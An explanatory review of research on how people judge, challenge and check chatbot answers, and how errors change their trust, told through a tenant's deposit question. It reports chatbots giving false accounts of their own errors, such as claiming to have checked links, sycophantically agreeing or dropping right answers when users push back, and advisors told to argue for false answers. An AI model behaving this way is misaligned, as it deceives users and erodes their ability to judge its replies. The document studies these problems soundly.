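Explanations may help more when readers can check them against the question. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Participants who saw a model's explanations answered 72.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. The group that saw explanations also corrected 47.5% of the model's mistakes, the highest rate among the four kinds of support. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a careful reader can test the argument, but the tenant can't work out a legal deadline by following the chatbot's reasoning.

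Explanations can also make people feel that they understand the model itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Finding errors in a chain of reasoning

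*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice specific flaws in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture and a description of a social situation, followed by step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "possibly" to sound hedged and "definitely" to sound confident.

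Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system. The d' values below are calculated from the group rates, with reports of an error in sound reasoning counted as false alarms.

| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | d' | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
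| Missing step | 39.4% | 0.7 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest errors to notice. Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, but a reader can notice a missing step only by working out what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to state, in which case not flagging it was not entirely a mistake.

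Omissions may also be the most common of these errors in practice. Park and colleagues found them in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning they examined from six models that can process images. GPT-5.2 did most of the labelling, and people checked a sample.

People who missed an error trusted the flawed reasoning almost as much as sound reasoning, with average trust scores of 3.12 and 3.23. Among people who caught the error, the average was 1.99. People who agreed more with the verdict also flagged fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less careful, but finding an error could equally have led people to reject the verdict.

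Confident wording made participants flag less often. They flagged 40.5% of the confident versions, compared with 47.0% of the neutral ones and 50.4% of the hedged ones, while their agreement and trust hardly changed. The paper interprets this as weaker error detection. But the averages appear to include sound reasoning, so they count false alarms as well as correctly identified flaws. Confident wording may have made people worse at recognising flaws or less willing to report any.

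The participants were asked directly to look for an error, which chatbot users are rarely asked to do. The topic also matters, because moral questions often have no agreed answer and people have strong opinions about them.

### When "I'm not sure" helps

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedging in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In September 2023, 404 American participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw replies from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong half the time. For one group, half of the replies began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but". All participants could look things up elsewhere.

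| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | – | 74.2% |

Only the first-person phrases had a statistically significant effect on these two measures. Participants who saw these phrases still did no better than people without the AI, who mostly searched the web themselves.

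The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges still helped because so many answers were wrong that almost any extra doubt improved accuracy. In the "I'm not sure" group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the system was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the system was right. At these rates, random hedges would lower overall accuracy if fewer than about 26% of the answers were wrong (3.0 / 11.4). For the impersonal phrases, the threshold is about 43%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis, but they show why the result may not hold for a more accurate chatbot.

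With an accurate chatbot, hedges are useful only if they appear more often in wrong replies. The user from the start of this section flags 40% of hedged replies and 10% of confident ones. Suppose 20% of the chatbot's replies are wrong, and it now hedges in 60% of its wrong replies but only 10% of its right ones.

| | Hedges unrelated to errors | Hedges more common in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged replies that are wrong | 20% | 60% |
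| Confident replies that are wrong | 20% | 10% |
| User's hit rate | 19% | 28% |
| User's false-alarm rate | 19% | 13% |

Her habits haven't changed, but she now catches more errors and flags fewer correct replies. She could do even better by flagging hedged replies more often.

Whether current models behave like the second chatbot depends on the model and the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task about judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found much better results for GPT-5 on medical questions. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.919, compared with 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5-nano.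 But GPT-5 got only about six of the 108 questions wrong, so its score is based on very few errors.

A more capable model does not always express its uncertainty better. Across 15 models and 200 questions, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence predicted whether a model would answer or decline better than it predicted whether the answer was right. On one test, Gemma 4 31B reported a confidence of 100 in 98.6% of its valid responses, so its ratings would give a user almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. These studies asked models to rate their confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about the wording of everyday replies.

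How often a chatbot guesses when it can't answer a question matters too. Suppose two chatbots can each correctly answer 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, the first guesses 10% of the time and otherwise replies that it doesn't know, while the second guesses 60% of the time. If every guess is wrong, the first gives three wrong answers, about 4% of the answers it gives, and the second gives 18, or about 20%. The first chatbot's answers therefore deserve much more trust, even if both sound equally confident.

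### Flattery and agreement

Users may also take a friendly or agreeable reply as a sign of quality. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied friendliness and agreement separately by having 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. Each version either praised the user or kept a neutral tone, and either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

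| | Adopted the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem less authentic when it came with praise, but more authentic when the tone was neutral. Perceived authenticity was linked to trust. Users may therefore suspect a chatbot that obviously flatters them but not one that agrees with them in a neutral tone. However, praise also made the chatbot seem more like a social presence, which was linked to higher trust.

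The differences are small, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising versions 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. The experiment measured trust in a discussion of opinions, so it doesn't show whether flattery makes people miss factual errors.

The agreeable versions do show why agreement can be worthless as evidence. They were instructed to emphasise only the benefits of self-driving cars to supporters and only the risks to sceptics, so two people with opposite views would each have found support. If the tenant tells such a chatbot that she thinks the deadline is 14 days, its agreement gives her no further reason to believe it. She would learn more by asking without mentioning a figure.

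### Presenting a chatbot as a companion

What people hear about chatbots can also affect how they read a reply. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. A fourth group saw no video. In the first study, with 470 participants, those who saw the companion video were more inclined to believe that language models have capacities such as intentions and memory. They rated 40 such capacities at an average of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 in the other groups.

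This did not make them trust the output more. They rated their trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among people who had seen the tool video. In a second study with 604 participants, the companion video again changed beliefs about mental capacities, but the videos had no detectable effect on overall reliance. Participants agreed with a chatbot's factual answers 74% to 77% of the time in all four groups.

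Contradictions reduced agreement more among participants who had seen the machine video. Across all groups, participants agreed with 85% of consistent replies and 62% of inconsistent ones. In the machine-video group, they agreed with 87% and 57%. Chen and colleagues put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often, so a contradiction did not predict an error, and people who treated it as a warning also rejected right answers. The larger drop therefore does not necessarily show better error detection. The extra caution would help only if a chatbot contradicted itself more often when it was wrong.

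### How users read each cue and what it is worth

| Cue | How users take it | What is known of its validity |
|---|---|---|
| Confident wording | It raises confidence in the answer and reduces the number of errors people flag. | It depends on the model and task. Stated confidence was informative for GPT-5 on medical questions, but not for five of six models on the author-age task. |
| Hedging | It lowers confidence and can prompt people to check. | It is useful if the chatbot hedges more often when wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues assigned hedges at random, so they did not measure this. |
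| Length | Longer explanations raise confidence. | Gap: Steyvers and colleagues set the length themselves, so they did not measure whether chatbots naturally write more when they are right. |
| Polish | Evaluators relied on form and fluency more as tasks became denser. | Gap: Oliveira and colleagues found polished errors that passed as credible, but this does not show how well polish predicts accuracy. |
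| Agreement with the user | It seems authentic in a neutral tone and less so alongside praise. | It is worthless if the chatbot agrees with everyone. Gap: Sun and Wang did not measure how well agreement predicts accuracy in ordinary use. |
| Specific detail | Some people take it as knowledge, like the participant in Swoopes and colleagues' study who was reassured by a variety of facts. | Gap: the experiments on explanations did not separate detail from length. A detail is most useful when the user can check it elsewhere. |

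## What users do after a doubtful reply

A user who doubts a reply can let it pass, challenge the chatbot or check the answer elsewhere. Of these responses, conversation logs record only the challenges, so researchers who want to study outside checks have to track what other sites and apps people open.

### Saying nothing

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, measured how often users react when a conversation goes wrong. They randomly sampled 100,000 English-language conversations from WildChat, leaving out immediate refusals and adversarial or explicit exchanges. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled 62,557 of the sampled conversations as failures, a broad category that includes wrong answers, replies that missed what the user wanted and conversations that ended before the user's problem was solved.

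| Label | What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible | Gave no overt sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Visible | Corrected the chatbot, complained or repeated the request | 7,632 | 12% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems but not others | 5,557 | 9% |

Much of this silence is due to short conversations. In 63% of the sampled conversations, the user wrote only one message and so never had a chance to object. Among conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

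Potts and Sudhof used AI annotators because a person may need to do extensive research to review even one conversation thoroughly. They read samples to define the categories. Three models then marked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a correction by the user, and Opus chose the final label from a short report of those signals without seeing the conversation again. GPT-5.4 chose labels in the same way for a test set of 10,000 conversations, and the two models agreed on 94% of decisions (kappa 0.84). These figures pool separate yes-or-no decisions about each of four labels (the three in the table and "no failure"). The rates for the individual labels imply that the models gave the same label to about 88% of conversations.

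That is still high agreement, but both models were reading the same reports. When they labelled the conversations directly, kappa fell to 0.62. For the "factual error" signal it was only 0.49, so the total number of failures is uncertain.

Users who say nothing about an error may still have noticed it. The "invisible" label covers both those who missed the error and those who noticed it and moved on. Erdal's (2025) master's thesis on how WildChat users respond to errors, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, describes a user who asked for a paragraph about a Canadian court case, Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec. The chatbot described the wrong events. The user repeated the case name, got the same account and left without comment. Within half a minute, someone at the same IP address made the same request in a new conversation and corrected the chatbot's errors in detail.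 The user evidently knew the case all along and had left because the answer was wrong.

To find out whether newer models fail less, Potts and Sudhof had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answer users' messages from 2,000 single-turn conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were again labelled invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user saw the new replies. The experiment is therefore good evidence that chatbots now fail less often, but not that users have become better at noticing failures.

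### Challenging the chatbot

Erdal looked for users who did object, starting with 97,729 English conversations that had at least six turns, no program code and little toxic language. Erdal searched these for user messages with words such as "wrong" and for chatbots that apologised twice in a row. This produced 24 conversations in which a user pursued an error over several messages, and the thesis analyses six of them closely. These users were unusually persistent, and the search found most of the conversations because the chatbot kept apologising, so the sample illustrates how users challenge a chatbot but can't be used to estimate how often they do so or how often they succeed.

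| What the user does | Example | What the user can learn from the response |
|---|---|---|
| Offers contrary knowledge | "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" | Whether the chatbot will adopt the correction. Its agreement does not confirm that the correction is right. |
| Asks a question with a known answer | Requests the lyrics of a hymn the user already has | Whether the chatbot gets this particular answer right |
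| Asks whether the chatbot made it up | "did you hallucinate?" | Very little, because the chatbot can produce a denial or a confession equally easily |
| Complains | "I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister" | Nothing about the answer |

Only a question whose answer the user already knows tests the chatbot against something outside the conversation. Some people ask such questions before they have any particular doubt. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026), 15 people thought aloud while they looked for health information with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Five wanted to test it before sharing personal details. Participants opened with questions such as "what are migraines?" and compared the answers with what they knew. A wrong answer to such an easy question is a serious warning,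 but a right one is little evidence that the chatbot will answer a harder question correctly.

One of Erdal's conversations shows that a user can challenge a chatbot at length without learning anything new. The user asked GPT-4 to describe the asteroid Perdix, and the reply began with the wrong catalogue number, 11195. When the user asked whether it wasn't 8758, the chatbot agreed and apologised but didn't explain the mistake. The user then asked why it had written 11195 and whether it had hallucinated, meaning invented information. The chatbot denied this and attributed the mistake to "an error in the information provided".

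The user again suggested that the chatbot might have hallucinated. The chatbot replied that it couldn't, because an AI has no sensations, and this time blamed a processing error. When the user objected that AI hallucination is well known, the chatbot explained the term correctly but still attributed this mistake to incorrect information. The user asked where it had found that information. It answered that there was no specific source and that it might have confused two asteroids. The user then gave up and asked for an overview of "Perdix (8758)", supplying the right number.

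Each explanation suited the latest question, but the explanations are inconsistent, because an error in information that someone provided is different from an error with no source. The last explanation may be true, but the user had no way to tell. The chatbot had no log of how it arrived at 11195, and it generated its explanations the same way it generates any other text.

Some of the chatbots' explanations are demonstrably false. When a user complained about three dead links to a laptop maker's website, the chatbot suggested that the link had changed "since I last checked". It had never checked a link, because the chatbots in WildChat had no tools.

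A chatbot's confession is no better as evidence. Another user first told the chatbot to make up answers when it didn't know them, and it later supplied several invented download links. When the user asked whether it had made up the websites, it answered "You got me there!" and apologised for misleading them. The links were fake, but the confession does not show that anything inside the system had intended to deceive, because the user's question suggested that motive and the reply followed the suggestion.

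An apology may repair a user's trust, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has corrected the error. In the conversation about the court case, the user pointed out that Nancy B. had herself chosen to end her treatment. The chatbot apologised, told the user "You are correct", and then described her as in a coma and unable to make decisions. It got the facts right only after the user pasted about 175 words of accurate information.

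Challenging a chatbot's reply can also fail when the user has a picture to look at. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation make charts in 60 ChatGPT sessions. Participants did limited checking, and their attempts to fix problems repeatedly failed. One participant followed ChatGPT's suggestion for tidying a cluttered chart, but clutter and duplicate colours still made the chart's conclusions hard to verify.

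### Why "Are you sure?" is a poor test

"Are you sure?" is an attractive challenge because users can ask it without knowing anything about the subject. It would be a good test if chatbots changed their wrong answers and kept their right ones. Erdal recounts an experiment in which Pütz and Esposito asked a chatbot whether 9791 is a prime number. It wrongly answered no. When asked "Are you sure?", it apologised and switched to yes. When asked "Are you now sure?", it apologised again and went back to no.

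In the FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues had a range of models complete classification tasks, then challenged their answers with questions such as "Are you sure?" The models frequently changed their answers, and their accuracy often fell. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that five leading AI assistants wrongly admitted mistakes when users pushed back. They traced this partly to training on human preferences, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one.

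Newer models differ more in how they respond to doubt. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four leading models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and followed up with "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" Some models abandoned correct answers under this pressure, while others strongly resisted. A model's initial accuracy did not fully explain its reaction, so users can't assume that a capable chatbot will stand by a right answer. Models can also abandon right answers without social pressure. *Who Flips?* (2026) instead presents them with a coherent argument for a wrong option, and collects the arguments that work best.

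Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated telling a chatbot that it is wrong from telling it what the right answer is, which users often do together. The tests used short factual questions and freely downloadable models such as Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. A bare "I think that's wrong" made answers unstable, turning some right answers into wrong ones but hardly ever the reverse. Proposing a specific answer was what swayed the models, and a plausible wrong one turned many right answers into wrong ones.

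In one test, Tran took 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had already repeated once when asked again, and tried several ways of correcting them.

| What the user did next | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|
| Kept asking again, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| Asked in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
| Gave the model the option of declining to answer | 0 of 81 |
| Supplied the right answer | 75% to 95%, depending on the wording |

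When allowed to decline, the model did so for 94% of these wrong answers, but also for 62% of the answers it had got right twice. A sentence retrieved from a reference text corrected 67% to 76% of persistent errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it didn't. These models are much smaller than today's leading chatbots, which may correct themselves more often. The results still show that treating agreement as confirmation is risky, because a chatbot may repeat an answer the user supplied.

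When a chatbot changes its answer after a user asks "Are you sure?", the first answer may still have been right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot is right 80% of the time and that, when asked, it changes 30% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it will change 60 wrong ones and 160 right ones, so 73% of the answers it changes were right. Of the answers it keeps, 18% are still wrong, compared with 20% of all its answers before the question.

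### Who checks elsewhere

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who could check a chatbot's answers in any way they liked. Their 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Its answer to each question appeared automatically, and participants could ask it follow-up questions. For each participant, three answers were right and three, chosen at random, were wrong.

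Each participant also used either a neutral or a warm chatbot, assigned at random. The warm one gave the same answers rewritten with emojis and emotional language, beginning with "Amazing question!" A button on each page opened ordinary Google results, and participants could also use other websites and chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages participants opened.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. Whether participants checked depended far more on the person than on the question. They were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (p = .92 for ordinary websites and p = .59 for AI sources).

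Trust was the most consistent predictor. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open ordinary websites or other AI sources, and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as existing before the task, but they measured it afterwards, when the chatbot had already given everyone three wrong answers. Participants who checked were more likely to discover these errors and may have trusted chatbots less as a result, so the link could partly reflect the effect of checking on trust.

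The warm chatbot did not make people check less, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with wrong answers (p = .030). The paper emphasises this result, but the effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Across all answers, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = .077). Warmth also did not detectably reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one.

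The most surprising result concerns what people consulted. The table's figures, calculated from the paper's coefficients, show how the odds of a correct final answer changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in an activity.

| Activity | All answers | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening other AI sources | × 1.22 (p = .008) | × 1.70 (p = .019) | × 1.12 (p = .33) |
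| Opening ordinary websites | × 0.97 (p = .66) | × 0.87 (p = .43) | × 1.08 (p = .59) |
| Messaging the same chatbot | × 1.22 (p = .006) | × 1.19 (p = .28) | × 1.25 (p = .11) |

Consulting more AI sources predicted accuracy, while searching the web did not. Yazan and colleagues suggest that checking with other AI tools could be a useful strategy, but in their own analysis the link was clear only when the chatbot was already right and another AI could confirm its answer. People who used more AI sources overall were more accurate, but a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used more than usual (p = .98), so people who consult several AI tools may simply be better at this kind of task.

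The participants may also be unusually comfortable with technology, since most people abandoned the survey when they learned they had to install the tracking extension. The experiment didn't randomly assign anyone to search the web or ask a second chatbot, so it can't show how either would affect people who don't normally do it.

### When different sources make the same mistake

Web search may have looked useless because of how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted questions that chatbots get wrong, and these were often ones on which websites conflict. They took the wrong options from common misleading search results. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites describe it as the first. Another was which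 South American country comes second to Brazil in plant diversity. Colombia is second by recent figures, but Venezuela ranked higher in Wikipedia's list.

A participant who checked the elephant answer could therefore find several websites that agreed with the chatbot. Yazan and colleagues found that the AI summaries above search results were also prone to errors on these questions. A chatbot that searches the web, an AI summary and a person using Google may all rely on the same bad page. Many participants said they chose an answer mainly because sources agreed, but agreement is much weaker evidence if the sources copied one another.

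Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time, and a second one gives the same answer in 85% of the cases where the first is right. If the second repeats only 10% of the first one's errors, an answer they agree on is wrong about 3% of the time. If it repeats 60% of them because both rely on the same websites, an answer they agree on is wrong 15% of the time. The user sees two chatbots agreeing in both cases and can't tell which case she is in.

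### Ranking the checks

The less a check shares with the original reply, the more it can add. No experiment has compared all the usual checks, so the order below, from least to most independent, is based on what each one shares with the reply. In the example, the chatbot has told the tenant that her landlord has 30 days to return her deposit, but the legal period is 21 days.

| Check | What might happen | What it shares with the reply |
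|---|---|---|
| Asking "Are you sure?" | The chatbot apologises and changes its answer to 14 days. | The model and the whole conversation, including the wrong answer |
| Asking again in a new chat | It answers 30 days again. | The model, with everything it learned in training |
| Asking a different chatbot | It also answers 30 days, having found the same renters' blog. | Often the same websites and some of the same training text |
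| Opening the link the chatbot gave | The page is real but covers another city. | The chatbot's choice of page |
| Searching the web and comparing sites | Three sites give 30 days and one gives 21. | Possibly the misleading pages that the chatbot used |
| Finding the rule on the city's own website | The page gives 21 days. | Normally nothing, apart from the question |

The middle of the order is debatable, because a second chatbot may find a better page than the one the first chatbot linked to. The link ranks higher here because it lets the tenant read what someone else wrote. It only helps if she opens it and can understand what she finds. Most participants in Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment never opened a link. Three people in Ramesh and colleagues' study asked the chatbot for references, but the sources were sometimes research papers too technical for them to use. Five others compared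 its answers with health websites they already knew, such as Mayo Clinic.

A source that is independent of the chatbot may still be inaccurate. A neighbour who has never used a chatbot, for example, may know nothing about deposits. The city's website is last in the table because it is independent, but it deserves the most trust because the city is responsible for the rule. If the page is unclear, the tenant can call the housing office.

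The weaker checks can still be useful when their results differ from the reply. If a new chat gives her 14 days, she knows she needs to look further.

Her wording can also make a good check less independent. A search for "landlord 30 days deposit" tends to return pages that mention 30 days, including pages about other cities. Leaving the figure out is better, as it is when questioning a chatbot.

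## How noticed errors change later trust

Suppose the tenant finds the 21-day rule on the city's website and learns that the chatbot's answer of 30 days was wrong. Next she wants to ask the chatbot how much her landlord may deduct for a worn carpet, and to have it make her letter to him more polite. She could doubt only what it writes about local rules, doubt everything it writes, or trust it as much as before.

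How much a user should doubt a chatbot's next reply after an error depends on what the two replies have in common. Suppose she thought it equally likely that the chatbot answers 90% or 50% of questions about local housing rules correctly, so she expected 70%. By Bayes' rule, one wrong answer raises the probability of the lower figure to 83%, and she should now expect about 57%. The error should have little effect on her trust in the chatbot to reword a letter, because that requires no knowledge of housing law.

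Other errors justify broader doubt. If the chatbot claimed to have read a page it never opened, she should doubt its other claims to have read pages, on any topic. If someone set it up to mislead her, she should doubt all its replies. And if she believed that chatbots never get facts wrong, a single error is a good reason to trust them less in general.

### The expectation that people give up on a machine that errs

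Older research suggests that people overreact to an algorithm's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in all five studies, but participants who had seen its results, including its mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Seeing a person make larger mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in that person.

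Later studies found that this reaction depends on what people believe about the machine. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithms that err partly because they assume algorithms can't learn from mistakes. A meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), found that people prefer AI to humans when they consider it more capable and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation. These general preferences don't show what a chatbot user does after catching an error.

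### Building a track record in four conversations

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was on which day a sourdough starter that doubles every day reaches half its day-10 size (day 9). The questions were hard enough that participants in the first experiment got only 49% right.

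Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an advisor, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's own answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two, and it always disagreed in the fifth. Participants who received feedback saw the correct answer after each conversation.

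| Experiment | Participants | Advisor | Feedback | Fifth question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | GPT-4.5 | Yes | One the participant was unsure about |
| 2 | 128 students | GPT-4.5 | No | One the participant was unsure about |
| 3 | 420 students | GPT-4.5, in conversation or as a one-line hint | Yes or no, at random | One the participant had answered correctly and confidently |
| 4 | 386 American adults, some of them acting as advisors | GPT-5 or another participant | Yes | One the participant had answered confidently |

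The next table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. The figures in brackets show how far their confidence moved towards that answer. A move from complete certainty in one answer to complete certainty in the other is 100 points.

| Condition | Advisor had been right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, feedback | 95% (48) | 80% (30) | 61% (19) |
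| Experiment 2, no feedback | 90% (46) | 88% (43) | 89% (45) |
| Experiment 3, conversation with feedback | 67% (61) | – | 21% (24) |
| Experiment 3, conversation without feedback | 38% (35) | – | 48% (42) |
| Experiment 4, GPT-5 with feedback | 90% (82) | 55% (48) | – |
| Experiment 4, human advisor with feedback | 51% (44) | 45% (42) | – |

The researchers preregistered the main comparisons, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. With feedback, participants followed an always-right advisor more often than an always-wrong one. Without feedback, the advisor's track record made no detectable difference, although the researchers had predicted that it would. Experiment 3 gives the best evidence that feedback caused this contrast (p < .001), because it assigned feedback at random. The effects of smaller differences in track record were harder to detect. In Experiment 1, neither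 measure showed a statistically significant difference between advisors that were right half the time and advisors that were never right.

In Experiment 3, participants also seemed to learn from feedback without a conversation. When the advisor only displayed a one-line hint, 25% followed it if the advisor had always been right before, and 6% if it had always been wrong. The preregistered analysis found no evidence that the track record mattered less for hints than for conversations. Participants may simply have learned how often the advisor's answer was right.

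Trust in the AI was high from the start. In Experiment 4, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation. After four correct answers, the figure was 90%, and the preregistered test found no significant increase. That test was flawed because GPT-5 argued for true answers more often in the first conversation than in the fifth. An exploratory comparison that removed this imbalance found a rise from 74% to 90% (p = .041), so a record of correct answers may still add some trust.

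In exploratory results from Experiment 1, trust fell as feedback accumulated. Among participants who disagreed with the always-wrong advisor, 56% adopted its answer in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The rise to 61% in the fifth may not mean that trust recovered, because participants were unsure about that question. Jones and colleagues estimated a participant's probability of switching by chance as (1 − c)/2, where c is their initial confidence from 0 to 1. The average chance rate was about 40%, below the 61% who switched in the fifth conversation, so four confirmed errors had not removed the advisor's influence.

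### Doubting an answer without doubting the advisor

Without feedback, participants had little chance of learning how often the advisor was right. For each participant, the researchers chose four questions the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. An advisor that was always right agreed with the two correct answers and disagreed with the two incorrect ones, while an advisor that was always wrong did the reverse. Either way, the participant saw an advisor agree twice and disagree twice about answers that felt equally certain, so they had to judge the arguments to tell the two advisors apart.

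In an exploratory analysis of the first four conversations in Experiment 3, participants without feedback adopted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own but only 48% of the false ones, so some apparently noticed errors. Yet those who had talked to the always-wrong advisor trusted it no less on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

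However, people who keep their answer haven't necessarily caught an error. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so they had good reason not to treat every disagreement as the advisor's mistake. The result shows that people may resist a false claim without drawing a wider lesson from it, but not that they ignore errors they have confirmed.

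Participants' ratings sometimes reflected the advisor's accuracy more than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, they rated how often the advisor had been wrong at 3.0 out of 7 when it had always been right and 4.0 when it had always been wrong, but followed its advice about equally often in both cases. Even with feedback, participants could not tell why the advisor was wrong. In Experiment 1, those whose advisor had always been wrong rated honest error at 5.7 out of 7 as an explanation and deliberate instruction to mislead at 5.9. The cause matters for later trust because ignorance of physics would give little reason to doubt the advisor on other subjects, whereas an instruction to mislead could affect any reply.

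Feedback also did not clearly make people better at recognising false claims. On the fifth question in Experiment 1, participants adopted 76% of the advisor's true answers and 82% of its false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. But knowing the advisor's record could not have helped them on that question, because the researchers made the advisor right half the time regardless of its record.

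Prior knowledge seems to have helped more. In an exploratory analysis pooling all four experiments, participants who were 90% confident in their initial answer were an estimated 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true correction than a false one. For those who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point.

These experiments may overstate how easily people follow bad advice. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, and the researchers had instructed the models to argue persuasively for false answers, an instruction ordinary chatbots seldom receive. The five conversations also took place in one sitting, so they can't show what people learn over months of use.

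### When a chatbot corrects itself

Users may also learn of an error from the chatbot itself. For *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) recruited 120 people online, in three groups of 40, to talk to a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew, a web page, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected the claim. On seven-point scales, participants rated their belief in the claim before and after the correction, and then rated Drew.

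| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced belief in the claim by similar amounts, but Drew seemed more credible after correcting itself. The differences in trustworthiness and expertise were each about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. These estimates are imprecise, partly because the statistical tests appear to include only 102 of the 120 people. Drew's advantage in trustworthiness over the Dr. Kerry group could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4 points.

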